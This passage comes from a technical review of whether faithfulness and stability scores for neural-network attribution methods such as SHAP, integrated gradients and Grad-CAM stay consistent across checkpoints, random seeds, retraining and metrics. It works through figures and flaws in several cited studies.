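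Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, each with a random pair of species and one of five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them reached at least 95 per cent accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. The researchers also computed this share at intermediate epochs. It rose fairly steadily with accuracy for SHAP on watermarks, but the trend was very mild or noisy for the other combinations of method and alteration.

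This measures agreement with a known answer rather than giving a faithfulness score, but it is good evidence about faithfulness because the network's accuracy guarantees that it uses the altered region. It shows that attributions can fail to follow a real change in what a network relies on. The same design would work well for studying a plateau, because once accuracy is close to 100 per cent, the correct share stays close to 1, and any further movement in the measured share would be an error of the attribution method. Zhou and colleagues also plotted their results against accuracy and did not examine the plateau separately.

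### Two checkpoints with the same performance

The only comparison of faithfulness scores at level performance comes from simulated robots. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained a graph network to steer three robots to their goals without collisions. Each robot observes only its own position, speed and goal, so it depends on messages from the others. Three methods explained the network by giving importance values to the communication links. GraphMask keeps or drops each link outright, GNNExplainer searches for a weight for each link, and AttentionExplainer reports the network's attention weights.

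Write F(G) for the network's output with all links, F(S) for its output with only the links in the explanation, and F(G∖S) for its output with those links removed. The main score is

delta fidelity = |F(G) − F(G∖S)| − |F(G) − F(S)|

The first term resembles comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, so a higher score is better. GNNExplainer and AttentionExplainer give links weights between 0 and 1, so for these methods "removing" a link means reducing its weight. A second score is based on the divergence between the network's output distribution with all the links and its output distribution with only the links in the explanation. This score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

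Kailas and colleagues scored explanations at three points in training. Their text gives these as 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the run, but their figure and table give 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The results below show how well the robots performed at each point under ordinary training.

| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of robots reaching their goals | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
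| Average reward | 2.34 | 2.37 | 2.20 |
| Average steps to finish | 128.3 | 50.8 | 47.5 |

Performance was effectively level between the second and third checkpoints, since the small differences in reward and steps are well within the spread between episodes. Kailas and colleagues report that delta fidelity improved over training for GNNExplainer and AttentionExplainer, but they show the scores only in a figure and do not say how much of the improvement came after the second checkpoint, when performance had levelled off. The ranking of methods was steadier. GraphMask had the worst scores throughout, and GNNExplainer was the best method for the ordinarily trained network.

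Faithfulness therefore improved with training in this study and got worse in that of Wang and colleagues. The explanations may have developed differently in the two studies, but the different metrics could also explain the disagreement. If all of a network's outputs double, delta fidelity doubles, which counts as an improvement whenever it is positive, but the unfaithfulness measured by Wang and colleagues quadruples, which counts as worse faithfulness.

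Kailas and colleagues also trained a second network with a penalty on the entropy of its attention weights, which is high when a robot spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few others. They measured how different an attention explanation is from its complement by summing |2α − 1| over all attention weights α. For three robots, the sum is 3 if attention is uniform and 9 if each robot attends to only one. With the penalty, AttentionExplainer went from second best to best, with little or no loss in task performance. This fits the earlier toy models, in which concentrated weights allow a better score. It also suggests that the score may have improved during ordinary training because attention became more concentrated as the robots learned.

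Two checkpoints of one small network, with no repeated training runs, provide very little evidence. They don't show whether a faithfulness score settles, drifts or fluctuates after performance levels off.

### Chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning

Studies of explanation drift are a little more common. The most detailed is Elangovan and Ting's *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026). They trained three image networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. All three had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. Elangovan and Ting trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs, then all the layers for the next ten at a tenth of the learning rate. They compared heatmaps from epochs 8 and 19.

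The heatmaps came from two related methods. LayerCAM weights each location in a late layer by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ combines gradients into weights designed to capture several instances of an object. To compare two heatmaps, Elangovan and Ting scaled each to run from 0 to 1, kept the locations above 0.2, and divided the area the two maps shared by the total area they covered, which gives 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical regions. They also computed the ordinary correlation between the two maps. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks had classified correctly at both epochs, so that no difference could come from a corrected mistake.

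| | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at epoch 8 | 0.935 | 0.911 | 0.767 |
| F1 at epoch 19 | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Overlap of heatmaps, LayerCAM | 0.699 | 0.519 | 0.777 |
| Overlap of heatmaps, Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 | 0.383 | 0.643 |
| Correlation of heatmaps, LayerCAM | 0.368 | 0.403 | 0.220 |
| Correlation of heatmaps, Grad-CAM++ | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.386 |

(F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the network finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, here averaged over the five classes.)

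When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 has the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting rightly conclude that any claim that a network's explanations are stable should name the attribution method. Their results also show that a claim about drift has to name the drift measure, because under both methods, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses their ranking by overlap. ResNet50V2, for example, ranks last on overlap and first on correlation.

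InceptionV3's high overlap is weak evidence that its heatmaps stayed stable, because overlap depends heavily on how much of the image the heatmaps cover. Two unrelated regions that each cover a fraction q of an image at random have an expected overlap of about q/(2 − q), which is 0.78 when q is 0.875. A heatmap that is above the threshold almost everywhere would therefore get a score like InceptionV3's even if its pattern had changed completely. The correlation of 0.220 suggests that the pattern did change considerably.

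The switch at the top of the ranking is also fragile. Elangovan and Ting weighted the classes by rarity, so tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, carries 53 per cent of the weight in each overlap figure. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 clearly beats DenseNet201 on tuberculosis (0.775 against 0.617) but loses on normal images and COVID-19. In their paired test, the average difference between the two networks under LayerCAM is only 0.019, which they class as a negligible effect. ResNet50V2's last place on overlap is much more secure.

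The experiment has a serious weakness as evidence about a plateau, because unfreezing the layers between the two epochs makes it a comparison of two kinds of training. Performance also had not levelled off in all three networks, since InceptionV3's F1 rose by 19.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. The reported AUC figures do not settle whether performance had levelled off, because they conflict. The text puts AUC at epoch 8 between 0.971 and 0.974, while the detailed results give 0.995 for DenseNet201, 0.993 for ResNet50V2 and 0.969 for InceptionV3.

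DenseNet201 comes closest to a plateau. Its F1 rose by only 0.6 points and its AUC, on the detailed figures, did not change, yet about 30 per cent of the combined heatmap area belonged to only one of the two epochs. Attributions can therefore move considerably while performance barely changes, at least when the network is unfrozen in between. It is hard to say how much of the movement the unfreezing caused without the overlap for two neighbouring epochs of the same phase. None of these figures measures faithfulness, so the epoch-19 heatmaps could be more faithful than the earlier ones, less faithful or equally faithful.

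### Attributions that settle early

Two other studies report attributions that change little after the first part of training. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on two tasks. One was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed an attribution for every token in 500 held-out examples by multiplying its gradient by its input value. The absolute values, scaled to sum to 1 for each example, are the explanation. Drift at epoch t is then

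Dₜ = average over the examples of [1 − rank correlation between the attributions at epochs t − 1 and t]

Drift fell early in training and then stayed low, while accuracy changed only slightly. In the ordinary runs, the best accuracy in any epoch was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points above the accuracy at epoch 3, so these models were close to a plateau, though a very short one.

Dhayalkar summarizes each run with a single number, the Reasoning Stabilization Point. It is the earliest epoch t at which the average of the drift values Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the run's median drift. It was always epoch 3, across both models, both tasks, three seeds and two experimental conditions.

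The agreement on epoch 3 follows from the definition. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If these fall steadily, their median is the average of the middle two, D₃ and D₄. Epoch 3 is tested on that same average, so it always qualifies. Epoch 2 never does, because it is tested on the average of D₂ and D₃, which is higher. Drift values of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04 give epoch 3, and so do 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, where the attributions have hardly settled at all. The evidence for settling is the shape of the drift curves, and the agreement on epoch 3 adds almost nothing to it. A longer run with the same rule could give a much later epoch.

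The second study, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, defines a family of stability scores, one of which applies to checkpoints. For a series of K checkpoints, with aₖ for the attributions at checkpoint k and d for a measure of distance,

ERI-M = 1 / (1 + average of d(aₖ, aₖ₊₁) over k = 1 to K − 1)

ERI-M is 1 if the attributions never change between checkpoints and approaches 0 as they change more. Sengupta and colleagues report an ERI-M of 0.987 for integrated gradients on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, so the attributions hardly changed.

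Their results on other data are less reassuring. They are average drifts for networks trained on brain recordings, phone-sensor movement data and Norwegian electricity demand. The first row below shows the scores the formula gives for the drift of integrated gradients. DeepLIFT is another method that traces an output back to the input features, and the last row is for random numbers used as attributions.

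| ERI-M | Brain recordings | Phone sensors | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Random numbers | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Random attributions score as more stable than DeepLIFT on all three datasets and more stable than integrated gradients on two. One of the drift values for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for a distance. Either the measure is flawed or the researchers computed it incorrectly, so these figures are poor evidence for or against the stability of these methods.

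ERI-M also depends on how often developers save checkpoints, which makes scores hard to compare across studies. Suppose the attributions move steadily in one direction over a run and cover a total distance of 1. With five equal intervals between checkpoints, the average distance is 0.2 and ERI-M is 0.83. The same run with fifty intervals has an average distance of 0.02 and an ERI-M of 0.98. The definition also doesn't require accuracy to have levelled off, and it allows models retrained with other seeds in place of successive checkpoints, so a score may not describe a plateau or even a single run.

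### Why low drift does not show a stable score

Even a trustworthy measurement of low drift would leave the faithfulness score free to change. To see why, write M(f, a) for the score of attributions a on model f, and compare checkpoints 1 and 2. The change in score splits into two parts:

change = [M(f₂, a₂) − M(f₂, a₁)] + [M(f₂, a₁) − M(f₁, a₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of replacing the old attributions with the new ones. The second is the effect of the model changing while the old attributions are kept fixed. If the attributions don't change, the first bracket is zero, but the second can take any value.

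In the invented film review, the second bracket accounts for the whole fall in comprehensiveness between checkpoints A and C. Between A and B, the two brackets cancel. Checkpoint A's attribution would have scored only 0.05 on checkpoint B, so the second bracket is −0.45 and the first is +0.45. Researchers with saved checkpoints can compute both brackets by scoring each checkpoint with its own attributions and its predecessor's, and they would learn much more from this than from a drift curve.

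Some drift measures can't detect changes that affect the score. Dhayalkar scales every explanation to sum to 1, so a model whose confidence grows while its features keep the same relative importance shows no drift, even though its comprehensiveness may change considerably. Rank correlation depends on every position in the ranking, but comprehensiveness with a short list depends only on the top positions. If the two most important words in a 20-word sentence swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.998, but a researcher who removes only the top word will remove a different one.

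Averages hide more. There are at least three ways this can happen:

- Averaging the attributions over many inputs before comparing them lets opposite changes cancel. Suppose a model has two features, and their attributions are (0.8, 0.2) on half the inputs and (0.2, 0.8) on the other half. If every explanation then reverses, the average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after.
- Averaging the drift itself avoids that but can still bury a minority. If the rankings reverse completely for 25 of 500 sentences and stay the same for the rest, average drift is only 0.1.
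- Comparing each epoch with the one before can make slow, steady movement look like settling. Many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large one, which a comparison with a fixed checkpoint, say the first on the plateau, would reveal.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets a perfect ERI-M, just as it gets the best possible max-sensitivity. Their CIFAR-10 network is a more realistic example of the gap between stability and quality. Its ERI-M was 0.987, but its output did not fall steadily when they deleted pixels in order of importance. They suspect that the attributions put too much weight on edges and textures. They conclude that reliability, by which they mean stability, is different from faithfulness.

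### Choosing a checkpoint by its explanations

If explanations vary between checkpoints of similar accuracy, developers could choose the checkpoint with the best ones. Dhayalkar recommends the Reasoning Stabilization Point for this purpose, but attributions can also stabilize when a model relies on a shortcut. In one of the paper's experiments, Dhayalkar added a special token to 80 per cent of the training examples, with a different token for each label, so that the models could learn to use it as a shortcut. The share of attribution on this token peaked near epoch 3, the epoch that the rule selects. On the validation examples, which had no such tokens, the best accuracy in any epoch was 0.3 to 1.8 points higher than at epoch 3. The experiment did not test whether explanations from the selected checkpoint were more faithful than those from the others.

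Sengupta and colleagues propose choosing among equally accurate checkpoints by stability. They tested this on simulated electricity data, where the most stable checkpoint also had the lowest loss, so choosing by stability made no difference. They describe the test as a sanity check.

A faithfulness score would be a more relevant criterion than stability for choosing a checkpoint, provided that the checkpoints compared are equally accurate. On the metric of Wang and colleagues, the least accurate checkpoints had the most faithful explanations, so a developer who looked only at that score would pick a barely trained network. Even among equally accurate checkpoints, the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to chance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better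 than the true value. Given how much RISE's deletion score on VGG16 varied between repeated measurements, that would be an apparent gain of nearly 0.004, more than RISE's lead over LIME. A developer who selects a checkpoint by its faithfulness score should score it again, with new random masks and on new inputs, before reporting how faithful its explanations are.

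## Repeated measurements with new seeds, retrained models and other metrics

To judge a change in a faithfulness score between two checkpoints, researchers need to know how much the score varies for other reasons. That variation has at least three sources: the sample of inputs or features, the training run that produced the model, and the metric.

### New samples from one model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) isolated the effect of sampling in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, a study of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained simple classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP and other methods to give each feature an importance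 value. To check these values, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the gap between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. Their faithfulness score is the rank correlation between the sizes of the importance values and the sizes of these changes. It is 1 if the two rankings match and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The published score came from 20 features drawn at random from a pool of 116. Xie and Al-Moubayed then repeated the draw with ten seeds, keeping the model, the attributions and the measured effects the same.

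| Attribution method | Published draw | Mean of ten draws | Standard deviation | All 116 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | −0.083 | 0.264 | 0.184 | 0.241 |
| Classifier weights, linear classifier | −0.186 | 0.140 | 0.197 | 0.134 |
| SHAP, small neural network | −0.298 | 0.189 | 0.254 | 0.210 |
| Gradient × input, small neural network | 0.202 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.195 |

SHAP looks useless for the linear classifier on the published draw, which was 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. All ten draws gave a correlation at least as far from zero as the published one. In three of the four rows, the published score and the mean have opposite signs.

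The small sample is enough to explain this. With 20 unrelated pairs of values, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23, and slightly less when the pairs are drawn from a pool of only 116. If two checkpoints were scored on separate draws of 20 features, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.26 even if nothing had changed. Using the same features for both checkpoints would remove part of this noise.

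Scoring the whole pool removes the randomness of the draws, but some uncertainty remains. For the linear classifier, Xie and Al-Moubayed give a 95 per cent interval of 0.149 to 0.382 for the mean of the ten draws. This is too narrow for features in general, because the ten draws reuse the same 116 features. Treating those features as a single sample gives a rough interval of 0.06 to 0.41. SHAP therefore probably does better than chance here, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain.

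### Two runs of the same classifier

Retraining changes the model itself. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) built classifiers on BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. All four are pretrained encoders, networks that turn text into lists of numbers. The classifiers judged sentiment in three datasets, made up of financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and whole film reviews (IMDB). In a fourth, they identified people's professions from short biographies. Test accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.95.

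Zafar and colleagues trained the classifier twice for each of the 16 combinations, changing only the random starting parameters of the classification layers on top of the encoder. The two runs made the same prediction on 88 to 98 per cent of examples, and attributions were compared only on those examples. To measure overlap, they took the top quarter of tokens from each run and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one.

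One SST-2 sentence describes a film as a "deftly wrought suspense yarn". Both runs of a classifier labelled it positive, and each run's list had six tokens. The lists shared only "at" and "yarn" out of ten different tokens, an overlap of 20 per cent. The next table gives the average percentage overlap across the four datasets. Its last column compares a trained classifier with a copy whose classification layers Zafar and colleagues replaced with random ones.

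| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa | All encoders | Trained and random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 69 | 56 | 77 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 63 | 61 | 74 | 70 | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 53 | 40 | 74 | 59 | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 60 | 70 | 63 | 65 | 29 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input.)

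An average overlap of 65 per cent indicates more agreement than it seems to, because two lists of equal length with that overlap share about 79 per cent of their tokens. Random lists would have an overlap of only about 14 per cent. But the overlap varied widely. For integrated gradients, it was 35 per cent for RoBERTa on financial headlines and 82 per cent for DistilBERT on IMDB.

SHAP and SmoothGrad use random samples, so some of their disagreement would appear even between two explanations of a single model. Plain gradients have no such noise, and their overlap was still only 68 per cent, so retraining does change attributions. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be one reason, since a review often contains several words of praise. The collinearity theorem describes the same situation. The differences between encoders are less certain, because each combination has only one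 pair of runs.

Zafar and colleagues also measured the flip fraction, which they call infidelity (a different metric from the infidelity of Yeh and colleagues). They removed tokens by replacing them with the "unknown" token. They report the results only for the first run of each pair, so their study shows that attributions change after retraining, but not whether the faithfulness score does.

### Why "untrained" models beat random attributions

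The study's most quoted result comes from the copies with random classification layers, which Zafar and colleagues call untrained. Explanations of these models also had better flip fractions than random orderings in 59 of the 64 combinations of method, encoder and dataset. In the other five, mostly for BERT on financial headlines, the method tied with the random ordering or did worse.

The table below shows average flip fractions in per cent. It leaves out RoBERTa on IMDB, where the model with random layers kept nearly the same prediction whatever the researchers removed, giving flip fractions of 99 or 100. (The text of the paper attributes this exception to DistilBERT, but the figures belong to RoBERTa.)

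| Ordering | Trained classifier | Random classification layers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 48 | 34 |
| SmoothGrad | 46 | 34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43 | 35 |
| SHAP | 27 | 23 |
| Random | 63 | 43 |

A lower flip fraction is better, so every method scores better on the models not trained to classify. Random orderings also flip the decision sooner on these models, which suggests that their decisions are easier to change. Compared with the random ordering, SHAP does better on the trained models, where it needs 43 per cent as many removals as random, against 54 per cent on the others. The raw flip fraction is therefore misleading here, and Zafar and colleagues sensibly recommend using an untrained model as a baseline.

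"Untrained" is also misleading, because the encoders kept everything they had learned. On SST-2, which has two classes of nearly equal size, the four models with random layers had accuracies of 0.21, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.80. The model with an accuracy of 0.21 would score 0.79 if its two labels were swapped, so it can distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. Words of praise and blame affect its output, and an explanation that picks them out can therefore be faithful.

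The shared encoder probably also explains the last column of the overlap table. Gradient methods trace the output back through the encoder, so much of their calculation is the same for both models. SHAP uses only the model's outputs, and its overlap dropped to 29 per cent when the classification layers were randomised. SHAP therefore responds properly to a change in the model by this test, while the gradient methods respond too little.

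### Two hundred seeds

Measuring how attributions vary across training runs in general takes more than two runs. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) at the Catholic University of Louvain therefore fine-tuned 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa. Each copy learned to separate news articles from opinion pieces. The seed controlled the starting parameters of the classification layers, the order of the articles and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. Among the 100 most accurate models, the best and the worst did not differ significantly in accuracy.

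Bogaert and colleagues explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They used two short texts that all the models had classified in the same way. A correlation of 1 would mean that models with different seeds gave identical explanations. Among the 100 most accurate models, the correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. It was lower still among the 50 models closest in accuracy, at 0.12 and 0.34, so similar accuracy is almost no indication that two models will have similar explanations.

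For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the number of exclamation marks. Training this model always gives the same solution, so its explanations never changed, but its accuracy was only 88.9 per cent.

These correlations suggest much less agreement than the overlaps Zafar and colleagues reported. The studies used different measures and explanation methods, but the amount of retraining may also explain the gap. Zafar and colleagues adjusted at most the last two layers of each encoder, while the Louvain researchers adjusted all of CamemBERT. Their follow-up, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert), supports this explanation. They compared fully trained models with models in which they trained only the classification layers and froze the encoder. For a text of 51 words, they kept the top seven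 words from each of 100 models. The 100 lists from models with a frozen encoder contained only ten different words between them, while those from fully trained models contained most of the words in the text.

The follow-up also replaces the correlation between pairs of explanations with the correlation between each explanation and the average of the others, which gives higher values for the same data. If every pair has a correlation of r, the correlation with the average of many explanations is about √r, so the earlier values of 0.15 and 0.42 would become roughly 0.39 and 0.65. Stability figures from papers that use different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

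*Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (Loncour, 2025), a master's thesis from the same group, reports that stability also depends on a text's length and coherence, and that texts with no words typical of either class have unstable explanations. Task difficulty did not predict stability. The two short texts in the first Louvain study are therefore too few for a general estimate. None of the Louvain studies scored the faithfulness of the varying explanations, so each explanation may have described its own model well.

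### Faithfulness scores across similar models

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) reports faithfulness scores for Rashomon sets, which are collections of models that perform about equally well on the same task. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two tasks, predicting Californian house prices and red wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. That left 16 models for houses, all boosted trees, and 27 for wine, a mixture of boosted trees and random forests.

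They shifted each feature in turn and measured the rank correlation between the size of its attribution and the change in the prediction. They also computed AOPC. The scores for SHAP varied across the models.

| | Lowest rank correlation | Highest rank correlation | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Wine quality | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

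For house prices, the scores are fairly steady, and any of the 16 models would support the same broad conclusion. For wine, the highest rank correlation is 75 per cent above the lowest, so reporting on a single model could be quite misleading. The scores differ even more between the two tasks, and their ranges don't overlap on either metric.

Some of the variation between models comes from differences in design, because the groups mix several kinds of tree models with different settings. Spieker and colleagues trained each model that involves randomness with four seeds, but they do not report the spread between seeds separately. They also scored only 50 test inputs. The variation in their results therefore combines the effects of model choice, seed and sampling, and is probably larger than retraining alone would produce.

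The study also tested whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models. When two models had different top features, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. SHAP explanations failed this check in 76 per cent of these cases on the housing data and 66 per cent on the wine data, close to the result for random attributions. Many of the disagreements therefore seem to come from SHAP, not from the models. The two models had different top features in only 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons.

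To separate retraining from sampling, researchers could score each retrained model several times on new inputs. If σₛ is the standard deviation between repeated scores of one model, σᵣ the standard deviation due to retraining, and K the number of scores per model, then

variance of the models' average scores = σᵣ² + σₛ²/K

Suppose each model gets four scores with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. Sampling contributes 0.04/√4 = 0.02, so retraining contributes √(0.05² − 0.02²), or about 0.046. Retraining would then account for 84% of the variance between the averages.

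### Retraining on newer data

Developers often retrain a model because its data have changed. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied this with card transactions and an Isolation Forest, a collection of random trees that flags a transaction as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The explanation method, ExIFFI, assigns importance to the features used in those splits. Ozechi scored each explanation by replacing its top five features with their training-data medians and measuring the relative change in the model's anomaly score, where a larger change is better.

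Ozechi took one forest, trained on the earliest 60 per cent of the data, and scored it on four later periods without retraining it. Its faithfulness score fell steadily from 0.0349 to 0.0317, a drop of 9.1 per cent. Since the model was fixed, the new inputs must account for the whole drop. Its fraud detection also worsened, with F1 falling from 0.27 to 0.20.

Changing the model had an effect of similar size. On the last period, four forests, each trained on a single later period, scored between 0.0289 and 0.0304, below the old forest's 0.0317. They may have scored lower because they had only a sixth as much training data. Forests trained on all the data up to each period scored higher than the old one. Ozechi does not report repeated runs with new seeds, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

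The study also scored old explanations on new models, which makes it possible to split a change in score into the two parts described earlier for checkpoints. On the second period, the old forest scored 0.0337 with its own explanations and the new forest scored 0.0407 with its own. The old explanations scored 0.0291 on the new forest. If all three figures refer to the same transactions, the change is

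0.0407 − 0.0337 = (0.0407 − 0.0291) + (0.0291 − 0.0337) = 0.0116 − 0.0046

Replacing the model without updating the explanations would have lowered the score by 0.0046, and the new explanations raised it by 0.0116. Over the four periods, old explanations scored 72 to 77 per cent as high as new ones, with no downward trend, and about 14 to 16 times as high as randomly chosen features. Old explanations therefore remain informative after retraining but cannot replace new ones.

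### Agreement between images

Another kind of repeatability concerns rankings. If SHAP beats LIME on one photograph, it should usually beat it on the next, or the choice of photographs will decide the result. Richard Tomsett and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for measuring how well human raters agree. As Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, describe the procedure, each image plays the part of a rater and ranks the explanation methods by their faithfulness scores. Then

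α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, while systematic disagreement gives a negative value.

Here are invented ranks for three methods on three images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Method B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Method C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

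Disagreement is the squared difference between two ranks. For method A, the three pairs of images give 0, 1 and 1, an average of 2/3. Method B also averages 2/3 and method C averages 0, so Dₒ is 4/9. Dₑ is the average squared difference over all 36 pairs of the nine ranks in the table, which is 1.5. Alpha is then 1 − 0.444/1.5, or 0.70. If the ranks on the third image had been random, alpha would usually be lower. If each method came first once, second once and third once, Dₒ would be 2 and alpha would be −0.33.

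Tomsett and colleagues found that rankings differed greatly from image to image. They also checked whether scores were consistent across metrics and across explanation methods. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) concluded that two metrics, one of them AOPC, were unreliable. Hedström and colleagues later evaluated ten metrics using other criteria and ranked Pixel Flipping first, although it is closely related to AOPC. How a metric is judged evidently depends on the evaluators' criteria.

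A low alpha is a serious problem for anyone choosing an explanation for one particular image, but less so for a benchmark that averages over many. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average over N images as

Nα / (1 + (N − 1)α)

In one experiment by Gomez and Mouchère, alpha was only 0.071 for 196 images of cars. The formula gives a reliability of 0.94 for the average, so another 196 images would probably produce much the same ranking. However, alpha describes a single trained network, so a high value does not show that the ranking would stay much the same after retraining.

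Gomez and Mouchère tried to raise alpha by changing how they trained their ResNet50 network. They added images with parts hidden or blurred, as in a removal test, and images with small changes designed to mislead the network. They also replaced the usual loss, −log p, with the focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class and γ is a setting. The extra factor is small when p is close to 1, which discourages overconfidence. They compared twelve explanation methods under eight metrics on five image datasets.

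All three changes together raised alpha by 0.083 on average, while the misleading images alone lowered it by 0.013. Alpha changed much more for individual metrics. On the car images, training with hidden parts and the focal loss raised alpha from 0.071 to 0.360 for a metric that hides the important regions, much like comprehensiveness. For a metric that hides the unimportant regions, like sufficiency, alpha fell from 0.606 to 0.496. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.1 to 86.2 per cent. Two networks of similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how consistently the same explanation method scores best across images.

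On photographs of birds, the same change in training made the ranking clearer. RISE came first among four methods for about 60 per cent of images before the change and more than 80 per cent afterwards. The study's statistical tests are less convincing. Gomez and Mouchère resampled the images 5,000 times and treated the results as data in a significance test. With so many artificial data points, even a tiny difference would be significant. The resampling also leaves out the variation between training runs, which could account for some of the smaller changes in alpha.

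### Metrics tested against known answers

Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so to check this, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored explanations of decision trees, whose reasoning anyone can read. A tree predicts by testing one feature after another, here the brightness of single pixels. The explanation lists the pixels tested for a prediction, with weights based on how much each test helped separate the training examples. The images showed circles, squares and crosses, on a black background in one dataset and on photographs of textures in another. The task was to predict a number calculated from the count of each shape.

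Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four metrics, including AOPC and infidelity, on explanations they regarded as perfect, so they expected perfect scores. The best metric was 30 per cent away from the expected value, and they concluded that existing metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

That conclusion is too strong, because Edin and colleagues showed with toy models that a correct explanation does not always get a perfect score. The pixel weights in the tree explanations are also questionable. If a tree tests a pixel that is already black, painting it black changes nothing, even though the pixel was part of the decision. The list of pixels is exact, but the effect of removing each one may not match its weight. The experiment does show that a score's distance from its ideal value cannot be read as the size of the explanation's error.

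### A steady score on a damaged network

A faithfulness score does not measure the quality of the model, even when the score is stable and correct. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, showed this by damaging a ResNet50 that classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They added random noise to the parameters in 5, 10 and then 30 per cent of its layers. In a separate test, they trained networks with the same percentages of wrong labels. Their faithfulness metric blacks out parts of the image, 15 per cent at a time, and correlates the change in output with the total attribution of the hidden pixels.

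The faithfulness scores barely changed for any of the explanation methods, even with the most damage. Fel and colleagues see this as a limit on what such scores can show. The definition of faithfulness would lead us to expect this result, since a faithful explanation will highlight irrelevant patches of background if noise makes the network rely on them. Fel and colleagues also compared explanations between networks trained on different parts of the data, and that agreement did fall as the damage increased.

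The choice of metric probably contributed to the steadiness. A correlation does not change when all the outputs are scaled by the same factor, so it does not detect one of the most likely effects of damage, and a developer who monitored only the correlation could have missed the damage to the ResNet50. The flip fraction responds to how easily a decision changes. It differed considerably between the trained classifiers of Zafar and colleagues and the copies with random layers, but a developer who relied on it alone could have mistaken the random layers for an improvement.

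## Comparisons across model families and attempts to make them fair

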